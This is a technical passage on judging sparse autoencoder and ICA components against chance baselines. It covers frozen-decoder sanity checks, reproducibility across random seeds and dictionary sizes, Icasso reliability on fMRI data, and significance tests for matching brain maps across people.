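where the variances are those along the principal axes of the data. If all 768 variances are equal, this gives 768. If half the total variance lies in 26 dimensions and the other 742 share the rest, it gives about 100. The best match among 16,384 random directions then rises from 0.14 to about 0.39.

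That changes how we should read some of the matches described earlier. Liu and Han's component for the word "after" had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE latent in GPT-2 Small, which is strong evidence of a shared direction if the chance level is 0.14 but weak evidence if it is 0.39. The other component's best match, at 0.10, is no better than chance at either level. To judge the "after" match from the directions alone, we would need to estimate how unevenly the model's activations are spread. The match has some other support, since the same latent was the most active one on the component's top example.

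The simplest way to account for this unevenness is simulation. A researcher estimates the covariance of the activations, draws random vectors with that covariance, scales them to length one, and matches them using exactly the same procedure as for real dictionaries.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every stability score next to the score that random dictionaries get on the same metric. When training was short and used a limited store of activations, reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity between two runs' decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised the similarity between decoder vectors, but agreement in the latents' activations and effects lagged behind. A similarity near chance can therefore mean that training stopped too early rather than that the model has no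 stable features.

### Why reconstruction needs a baseline too

SAE reconstruction needs a null because two almost unrelated dictionaries can rebuild the same data equally well, as in the previous section's example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the extreme case in which all the data lie along one direction.

Take data that are multiples of (1,0,0). One dictionary contains (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0). Five times the first plus five times the second gives (1,0,0) exactly, because the large second coordinates cancel. Another dictionary contains (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0.1, 0, −0.995), which also reconstruct the data perfectly. Any direction from the first dictionary has a cosine of 0.01 with any direction from the second, and all four have a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction that generated the data. (Negative multiples work the same way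 if each dictionary also contains the opposite directions.)

Real activations vary in many directions, so they constrain a dictionary much more than this. But experiments on artificial data with known features show the same gap. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found SAEs that reconstructed the data almost perfectly even though their directions were mostly far from the true ones.

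### SAEs with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured a chance level for the full set of tests researchers use to judge SAEs. They did this by training SAEs in which some parts had to stay at or near random values, rather than by calculation. If the tests detect real features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these partly random ones.

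They used three baselines:

- The *Frozen Decoder* has random decoder vectors that never change. Only the encoder can learn.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* starts with random decoder vectors and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The *Frozen Encoder* has random encoder weights, so a random projection determines what each latent responds to. The decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.

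The Soft-Frozen baseline came from observing an SAE early in ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder vectors had barely moved from their random starting points.

The team trained these SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, each 32 times the dimension of the model's activations. Each SAE saw 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The main designs were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent.

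There were four tests. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean.

For *interpretability*, a language model reads up to 15 text passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of it. A second copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The score is the average accuracy over 200 randomly chosen latents.

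*Sparse probing* finds the single latent that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures its accuracy. Random guessing gives 0.5 here as well.

*Causal editing* changes a fact inside the model by replacing some of the latents active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A trained mask determines which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

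In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures take the best baseline for each test, however, and the best baseline isn't always the same one. The full results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average, are more mixed:

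| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches it on probing but does badly on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches it on editing but is further behind on probing.

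The Frozen Decoder's probing score is not very surprising, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and this baseline's encoder trained normally. The Frozen Encoder tests whether the activations matter. Its latents were much less interpretable, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.638 is still well above 0.5, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute partly to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance, which is the best-match problem with accuracy in place of cosine.

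### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most successful baseline and the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any of its latents can reach a given feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct if "reach" means pointing exactly along the feature, but a latent can get much closer to a feature without reaching it. If r is the latent's random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the baseline allows the latent to become 0.8r + 0.6f. This vector has a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02.

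Adding several such latents together can also give a direction closer to f. If ten latents each lean towards f by this amount from different random starting points, their random parts mostly cancel in the sum, which has a cosine of about 0.92 with f. A Soft-Frozen dictionary may therefore learn a good deal about the model's features, spread over groups of latents. That might be why it does well on causal editing, where the mask can select many latents at once.

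The team also tried tighter limits. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 with the starting direction reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Even at 0.95, a latent can have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that if SAEs learned features spread over groups of latents, this would undermine their main use, because researchers label and manipulate latents one at a time. They also repeated the probing test with the five best latents instead of one, and the best baselines were still only 3.0% to 7.9% behind the trained SAEs. This supports their argument that a high score doesn't prove individual latents are features, but it doesn't show that the dictionary as a whole learned nothing.

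### The floor of the editing score

The causal editing results are hard to interpret without knowing the score's chance level. An edit that changes nothing fails completely on the target fact and succeeds completely on the others, so it should score about 0.5. One Llama baseline supports this. A JumpReLU SAE with a Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, so it had evidently learned nothing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing.

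The fully trained SAEs scored 0.527 and 0.533 on the same layer of Llama, and about 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma. These scores are barely better than making no edit, so it means little that the baselines came close to them. The only informative comparison is on layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.22 above the floor, the Frozen Encoder 0.14, and the Frozen Decoder 0.05. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, at 0.23 above the floor, was the only baseline that matched the trained SAE there.

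The statistics also favour trained SAEs more than the headline suggests. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs across models, layers and designs, using three random seeds for each. The trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21, and on editing in 20. With only three seeds per group, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons aren't evidence that the two perform equally well.

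These experiments refute the claim that good scores on the four tests prove that an SAE has found the model's features. A dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random got nearly the same interpretability score and the same editing score as an ordinary SAE. The experiments don't show that SAEs learn nothing from training, and Korznikov and colleagues write that their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several seeds where possible, and comparing the scores separately for each test. A design that beats all three by a wide margin would have much better support than one with a high score and no comparison.

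### Random language models

The frozen baselines randomise the SAE and leave the language model intact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SAEs find features even in networks with no learned structure.

SAE latents from an untrained transformer can get high interpretability scores because the text has structure of its own. The transformer gives each word a random vector that is the same each time the word appears. An SAE can learn the direction of the vector for "Paris" and get a latent that is active on "Paris" and little else. That latent could be described accurately and would get a high interpretability score, although the network has learned nothing about Paris.

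Finding a similar latent in an untrained network doesn't count against the claim that a latent tracks a property of the text, because the property is in the text either way. But if the claim is that the model learned to represent the property, the untrained network sets the chance level, and only a higher score in the trained model counts as evidence. This comparison matters most for latents that respond to single words, which are easy to find in any network. It should matter less for a latent that responds to an idea expressed in many different words, because an untrained network gives those words unrelated random vectors.

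We can't tell from either outcome whether the trained model uses the direction. An SAE on an untrained network might well produce a latent for French text, but removing its direction couldn't make the network worse at predicting French, because the network already can't do that.

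## Does the component return when the analysis is rerun?

A component can score well above chance and still be an accident of one analysis. Researchers check for this by repeating the analysis and seeing whether the component returns. They can change the algorithm's starting point or the data, and each change reveals a different kind of accident.

ICA and SAE training start from random numbers, so rerunning them can give a different solution. A component has *algorithmic reliability* if it returns from every random start on the same data. To test *statistical reliability*, researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data, usually by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, with replacement, so some samples appear several times and others not at all.

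The spikes that ICA finds when data are scarce show why both tests matter. A spike at one time point may come back from every start because it is the most non-Gaussian output ICA can find. But resampling 500 time points with replacement leaves out any given point with probability (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a spike there can't return in those samples.

Restarting is also uninformative for algorithms that have no random start. The ICA algorithms JADE and SIMBEC, for example, return the same components every time, so they would look perfectly reliable even on pure noise.

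### Icasso

Icasso is a widely used tool for these checks on ICA. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, used it on four algorithms that do have random starts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run ICA k times, each time from a new random start or on a new bootstrap sample.
2. Pool the components from all runs and compute the similarity σ of every pair, which is the absolute value of their correlation.
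3. Turn each similarity into a distance, 1 − σ, and group nearby components into clusters, with as many clusters as each run has components.
4. Compute a quality index for each cluster.
5. Represent each cluster by its *centrotype*, the member with the highest total similarity to the other members.

The quality index compares similarity inside the cluster with similarity to everything outside it:

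I_q = (average σ between two members) − (average σ between a member and a non-member)

Suppose three runs return two components each, and one cluster contains one component from each run. If the three similarities within the cluster are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, their average is 0.93. If the cluster's average similarity to the other three components is 0.10, I_q is 0.83. Suppose instead that the third run went wrong, and its component has similarities of only 0.55 and 0.50 to the other two in the cluster. The average within the cluster falls to 0.67. If the average similarity to the other three components also rises to 0.25, I_q is 0.42.

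Researchers customarily treat clusters above 0.8 as stable. That figure is a convention, not a chance level.

Runs can score a low index even when they find the same subspace. Suppose the data contain two Gaussian sources, a and b, which ICA can't separate. Five runs return a and b, and another five return the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. When Icasso sorts these 20 components into two clusters, each cluster will contain five original components and five rotated ones. The average similarity is 0.84 within a cluster and 0.35 between clusters, so I_q is only 0.48. All ten runs found the same plane, and only the axes within it changed.

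Wei and colleagues scanned two people. One received electrical stimulation to the lower back, and the other imagined or performed a foot movement. They ran Icasso ten times per algorithm, with 10 to 100 random starts. The table gives each algorithm's best median index. A reliable algorithm should produce clusters with exactly as many components as there were runs, and the last two columns count the clusters that didn't meet this standard.

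| Algorithm | Median I_q, stimulation | Median I_q, movement | Wrong-sized clusters, stimulation (of 120) | Wrong-sized clusters, movement (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| FastICA | 0.952 | 0.990 | 21 | 6 |
| EVD | 0.967 | 0.924 | 2 | 2 |
| COMBI | 0.919 | 0.976 | 48 | 13 |

All the medians are far above 0.8, but 40% of COMBI's clusters on the stimulation data had the wrong size, which the index alone would not have shown. The number of restarts made no significant difference to the index, and Wei and colleagues concluded that ten runs of Infomax are enough. They used one scan of each person and changed only the random starts between runs, so they tested the algorithms and not whether the components would return if the data were resampled.

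Like Icasso, RAICAR (ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility) repeats the analysis from different starts, but it measures reproducibility by the correlation between components' spatial maps.

### Running a different algorithm

Researchers can also analyse the same data with a different method. In spike sorting, for instance, they can run several sorting programs on one recording and compare the lists of spikes. Suppose one program assigns 1,000 spikes to a neuron and another assigns 900, with 800 occurring at the same times in both lists. A common agreement score divides the number of spikes found by both programs by the number found by at least one, which gives 800/(1,000 + 900 − 800), or about 0.73.

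A neuron that only one program finds is suspect, but that program may be the only one sensitive enough to detect it. Two programs may also agree because they make the same mistake. Infomax and FastICA both failed on the medium and large boxes in the fMRI simulations described earlier because their standard settings assume the same kind of source distribution.

For language models, the closest equivalent is to compare ICA with an SAE. Liu and Han found SAE counterparts for many, but not all, of their ICA directions, and even matched pairs often behave differently. An ICA component tends to respond strongly to a range of words related to a concept, while an SAE latent more often responds to a few specific words.

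Agreement between ICA and an SAE is better evidence than agreement between two SAEs, because ICA and SAEs optimise different things. They aren't fully independent, though, since sparse signals are also non-Gaussian. Liu and Han found that public SAEs' decoder vectors are much more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't reward this. Disagreement is weaker evidence, because ICA can return at most 768 components for GPT-2 Small, while an SAE can return tens of thousands.

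ICA can also fail to converge on language model activations. With one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, a standard fit converged fully in only 2 of the 12 layers. Scaling the activation vectors to unit length raised this to 8, and accepting a fit once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Most stability studies of SAEs test only algorithmic reliability. They train several SAEs on the same activations in the same order and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

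Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two such SAEs one to one by their decoder vectors, then again by their encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this strict rule, only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the output of a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B. For Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents, 42% were shared.

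They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in all. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, independently of the other comparisons, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So the same latents must repeatedly go unmatched, while others match almost every time.

Some latents that fail this test look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. On average, though, latents found with more seeds had higher interpretability scores.

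Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents each, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the reference and computed, for each of its latents,

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) × (number of other SAEs k in which maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7)

Here eᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i in the reference SAE, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decoder vector of latent j in SAE k, and N is 95. A latent with a match in 91 of the 95 SAEs has a reappearance rate of 0.96. The threshold of 0.7 is far above the best match expected among random directions.

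The mean rate was about 0.75, but few latents had rates near it. About 52% were *stable*, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were *unstable*, with a rate of at most 0.05. Requiring one-to-one matches gave almost the same result.

The automatic descriptions of unstable latents mostly concern spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tor". The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents. Stable latents more often respond to phrases or grammatical constructions, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

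### Whether the unstable latents matter

To measure how much the latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set N randomly chosen stable latents to zero and, in a separate test, 4N unstable ones. They used more unstable latents because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They then measured the SAE's explained variance and fed its reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

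Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and made the predictions only slightly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable latents harmed both far more. This is good evidence that the typical unstable latent contributes little by itself. The unstable latents may still be useful as a group, and another experiment suggests they are. The team built a new SAE from latents that had reappeared often across seeds and trained it briefly. Some of those latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction.

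Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds, yet they still got high interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one when interpretability didn't, so it is a useful addition to the tests in the previous section.

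### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Two SAEs can learn different directions that span the same space, just as the ten ICA runs found the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this explains the unstable latents.

They started with artificial data whose true features they knew. In a 32-dimensional space, they placed 80 features in general positions and another 20 in a single plane. Each data point combined eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. All the SAEs had to represent the same plane, but they could use different directions within it.

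On GPT-2, the *effective rank* of the unstable latents, which measures how many dimensions they use, was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The leading directions of one SAE's unstable latents also described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as those latents' own leading directions did.

The second result matters more, because two sets of latents can easily share a large space. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, an effective rank of 59% means about 450 dimensions. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of any vector, so two unrelated sets of latents would overlap heavily. The similarity between SAEs exceeds this baseline, but it might still arise only because activations vary more in some directions than others and every dictionary concentrates on those directions. And 450 dimensions is far too many to correspond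 to a single concept. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one possible mechanism for unstable latents, but not that it produces all of them.

### Why the published figures differ

Reported stability ranges from 30% to about 80%, partly because researchers measure different quantities. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors matched one to one, called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It reports a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

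Song and colleagues' 0.80 isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the first is an average cosine and the second is the share of latents that pass a threshold. Suppose 60% of the latents have a partner at cosine 0.95 and the other 40% have one at 0.5. The average cosine is 0.77, but only 60% of the latents pass a threshold of 0.7. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well would lower the share further. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

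Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a threshold, but with only three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The figures for TopK SAEs compare as follows:

| Study | Model | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share matched by encoder and decoder in one other SAE | 30% |
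| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,000 | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Share matched in at least 95% of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | Share matched in both of two other SAEs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

Stability also depends on how many latents are active at once. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. At 256, most latents were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose found a weaker version of the same trend, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

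Averages also hide large differences between common and rare latents. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. The rarest were active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens, or 50 to 1,200 times in a training set of 500 million tokens, so their low similarity may be partly due to having too few examples. A bootstrap could reveal this because it changes which examples each SAE sees, whereas changing only the seed does not.

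The studies contradict each other on which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU design with its penalty on the sum of the activations. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
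| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With a similar number of active latents, ReLU SAEs were far more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. JumpReLU matched the best reconstruction in the table with a third as many unstable latents as TopK, so better reconstruction doesn't always require the same loss of stability. The disagreement with Song and colleagues may come from latents that are almost never active. The ReLU SAEs in their experiments had many of these, which lowered the average cosine similarity.

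### Different dictionary sizes

Retraining with a larger dictionary is a harder test than retraining with a new seed. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE latents aren't the basic units of a model's representations, because the latents change with the size of the dictionary. In Paulo and Belrose's summary of this work, a larger SAE may replace one latent from a small SAE with several more specific ones, and training another SAE on an SAE's latents can break them down further.

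*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a vision model. In a dictionary with four times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, one component responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times that size, six components from their method had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original, and responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. The result of a stability test with a cosine threshold of 0.7 would depend on which of the six it compared with the original.

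Whether this counts against the original component depends on what is being claimed about it. "Golden retriever" and "golden retriever's tail" can both be properties the network represents. But nobody can claim that either dictionary lists the network's basic units.

Song and colleagues used artificial data to show how dictionary size affects agreement between SAEs. When an SAE had 160 latents for data made from 80 true features, the latents that best matched those features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them. Two such SAEs agreed at only 0.77, because each used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between SAEs to 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that the dictionary is too large or too small, and when it is too large, the SAE still recovers most of the true features.

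### When reruns agree for the wrong reason

SAEs that start from the same weights may agree after training because they never moved far apart. The Frozen Decoder from the previous section is an extreme case. If researchers trained it twice from the same random directions, its decoder vectors would agree perfectly, though nothing in them came from the language model.

This problem affected *archetypal SAEs*, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a more stable design. They clustered the activations and required every decoder vector to stay close to a weighted average of the cluster centres. The centres were the same in every run, and each decoder vector started at one of them.

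Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, pointed out that two such SAEs have identical decoders before training starts. They tracked the distance between pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M throughout training, measured as 1 minus the average best cosine. With shared starting points, the distance stayed at zero. When the archetypal SAEs started from different random weights, it fell from about 0.88, roughly what unrelated random directions would give, to 0.35. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed the convergence it was supposed to produce.

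They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting point. The table shows the results on the language model, using one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Distance between two runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal SAE's advantage over the ordinary one comes from the shared starting point, and the constraint made reconstruction much worse. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images (rabbits), with the original settings, so the constraint might help in other cases.

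They found a second source of false agreement in the cosine itself. If the activations have a large mean, the cluster centres all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine between two centres was 0.36 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards.

Shared random seeds may be common in public SAE collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably explains some of other researchers' success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of that collection.

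Duplicate latents can also inflate the score. When Choi and colleagues tested a version of their method on Pythia-160M, about a quarter of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others, and two runs agreed at 0.84. The complete method, which penalises near-copies, removed all of them and scored slightly lower, at 0.81.

ReLU SAEs can be stable and still wrong. In the earlier example of two dictionaries that fit the same data, their penalty favoured dictionary b even if dictionary a had generated the data, so SAEs trained with it would return b every time. The penalty could explain the high stability of ReLU SAEs in the same way, and retraining alone isn't enough to check whether it does.

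Latents from two SAEs can also pass a cosine threshold when the SAEs use different axes. Suppose a model stores compass bearings as points on a circle in a plane. One SAE might cover the circle with four latents pointing north, east, south and west, and another with four pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Each latent in the first SAE is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, which is a cosine similarity of 0.707. All four would therefore count as matches at a threshold of 0.7, although no latent in one SAE means the same as any latent in the other.

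Comparing activations would reveal the mistake, because the north and north-east latents respond to different ranges of bearings. Lim and colleagues made this comparison for their stable latents. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so most of the matches were genuine. They present this as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation, but it applies only to latents that had a match, and Gerasimov and colleagues used the subspace to explain latents that had none.

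Lim and colleagues also found that how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicts whether it will return. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure alone ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the latent is active. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because each SAE would have more freedom to rearrange them. A possible reason is that several SAEs independently devote many latents to the same important regions.

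### Immature training or several valid answers

Latents may fail to return so often for two main reasons. A unique decomposition may exist that SAE training isn't yet good enough to find, or some concepts may have several equally good decompositions, and each SAE learns one.

Results from longer training partly support the first explanation. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share fell early, then leveled off at about 8%.

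Better methods also improve agreement between runs. Choi and colleagues replaced the SAE's single-pass encoder with classical sparse coding, then re-estimated the sizes of the selected activations without the sparsity penalty, which shrinks them. Averaged over two vision models and two small language models, their decoder vectors had an agreement score of 0.84 between runs, compared with an average of about 0.71 for six SAE designs. The gain over the best of those designs was only 1.9%, but the gain in activation agreement was larger, at 13.3%. On artificial data, they also found a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed and how accurately they recovered the true directions.

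Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, changed the encoder instead. Each latent has a decoder vector and a matching row of encoder weights, which can point in unrelated directions after ordinary training. If a single latent with no offsets rebuilds a vector x perfectly, then x = (w_enc · x) w_dec, so x is a multiple of w_dec and w_enc · w_dec must equal 1. They imposed that condition on every latent. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, agreement between runs rose, reconstruction improved, and very few latents remained permanently inactive.

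We'd expect these gains if part of the instability came from poor training. They don't prove it, because a constraint can also make every run converge to the same one of several valid answers, as a sparsity penalty does.

Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2026. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe their view, a concept that occupies several dimensions can have more than one valid set of SAE directions, so we should expect different seeds to produce different sets. The compass bearings are an example, because more training would not make north a better axis than north-east. The artificial plane with 20 features shows that this mechanism can produce instability, and the 8% that remained after 10 billion tokens is consistent with it.

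Both explanations could be right about different latents. A latent for a rare spelling pattern may be unstable because the SAE had too few examples or too little room, while a latent for one part of a circle may be unstable because the choice of part is arbitrary. The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to compare the space that the unstable latents span in each run. They should span the same small space every time if there are several valid answers, but need not if the cause is poor training.

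### What a reader can report

If a latent returns in nearly all runs, a researcher can report a specific direction. The runs need to start from different weights, and the matched latents should point the same way and be active on the same inputs. A researcher might write that the French latent reappeared in 93 of 95 SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations from different random starts, at a cosine of at least 0.7. For an ICA component, the equivalent is an Icasso index above 0.8, a cluster with exactly one member from each run, and the same result on bootstrap samples. The statement should also include the dictionary size, because a larger dictionary might split the latent. Song and colleagues caution that even a highly consistent dictionary can lead to plausible but false explanations.

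If individual latents don't return but their span does, the researcher can report the subspace instead. To check this, the researcher can find r perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the decoder vectors of a group of latents from one run, and put them in the columns of a matrix U. If a latent from another run has unit decoder vector v, the share of v that lies in the subspace is ‖Uᵀv‖². For a random direction in d dimensions, the average share is r/d. That is 0.3% for a plane in 768 dimensions, so a share of 90% would be far above chance. For a subspace of 450 dimensions the average is 59%, so a high share would mean much less. A claim about a subspace doesn't identify particular directions within it, so the researcher can say that the model represents bearings in a certain plane, but not that it has a feature for north.

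If neither the latent nor its span returns, retraining gives no reason to report either. The latent may still be meaningful, because the other SAEs may have had too few latents or examples to learn it. The Supreme Court latent had no real counterpart in the second SAE, but anyone can still check whether it responds to country names in citations, and the answer doesn't depend on other SAEs.

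## Does it appear in other data?

Rerunning an analysis can't remove a fault in the recording. Suppose an electrode works loose and adds a burst of noise to 50 of 500 time points. Every random restart will find the burst, and essentially every bootstrap sample will include some of it, because the chance of drawing 500 points and missing all 50 noisy ones is about 10⁻²³. A recording from another day won't contain the burst.

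*Recurrence*, the appearance of the same component in separately collected data, is stronger evidence than stability because a rerun on the same data has the same noise, while a new dataset has its own. A component that matches across both datasets by more than chance must therefore reflect something they have in common. A failure to recur is harder to interpret, because the component may have been an accident, or the source may have been inactive or absent the second time.

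### Matching brain maps across people

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar turned this idea into a significance test for ICA. With 10 people and 48 components each, it works as follows:

1. Run ICA separately on each person's data, after reducing every dataset to 48 dimensions. This gives 480 brain maps.
2. For each pair of people, correlate every map from one with every map from the other, and keep only each map's best match.
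3. Turn each best match into a p-value, the probability that chance would produce one at least as good, using the null distribution described earlier.
4. Start a cluster from the two most similar maps, if their p-value passes a strict threshold.
5. Add maps from other people, at most one per person, as long as they pass a looser threshold.

The thresholds differ because Hyvärinen and Ramkumar think it is worse to report a cluster that doesn't exist than to add a wrong member to a real one.

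The strict threshold uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Ten people form 45 pairs, and each pair has 48 best matches, so there are 2,160 tests. To keep the probability of any false cluster below 5%, a match needs a p-value below 0.05/2,160, or about 0.00002. If the maps behave as if they had 40 dimensions, this requires a similarity of about 0.69.

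The looser threshold controls the *false discovery rate*, the share of added members that are wrong. Suppose a cluster has c true members, each from a different person, out of r people in total. Each member has one best match in each of the r − c remaining people, which gives c(r − c) chances for a wrong addition. If each chance has probability a of producing one, we expect c(r − c)a wrong additions, or (r − c)a for every true member. A cluster has at least two members, so this is at most (r − 2)a, and setting a to 0.05/(r − 2) keeps the rate below 5%. For ten people the threshold is 0.00625, about 270 times looser than the one for starting a cluster.

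Hyvärinen and Ramkumar count wrong members rather than wrong links because counting links makes mistakes look rarer than they are. A true cluster of 10 maps contains 45 links. If one false link brings in an eleventh map, 1 of the 46 links is wrong, compared with 1 of the 11 members.

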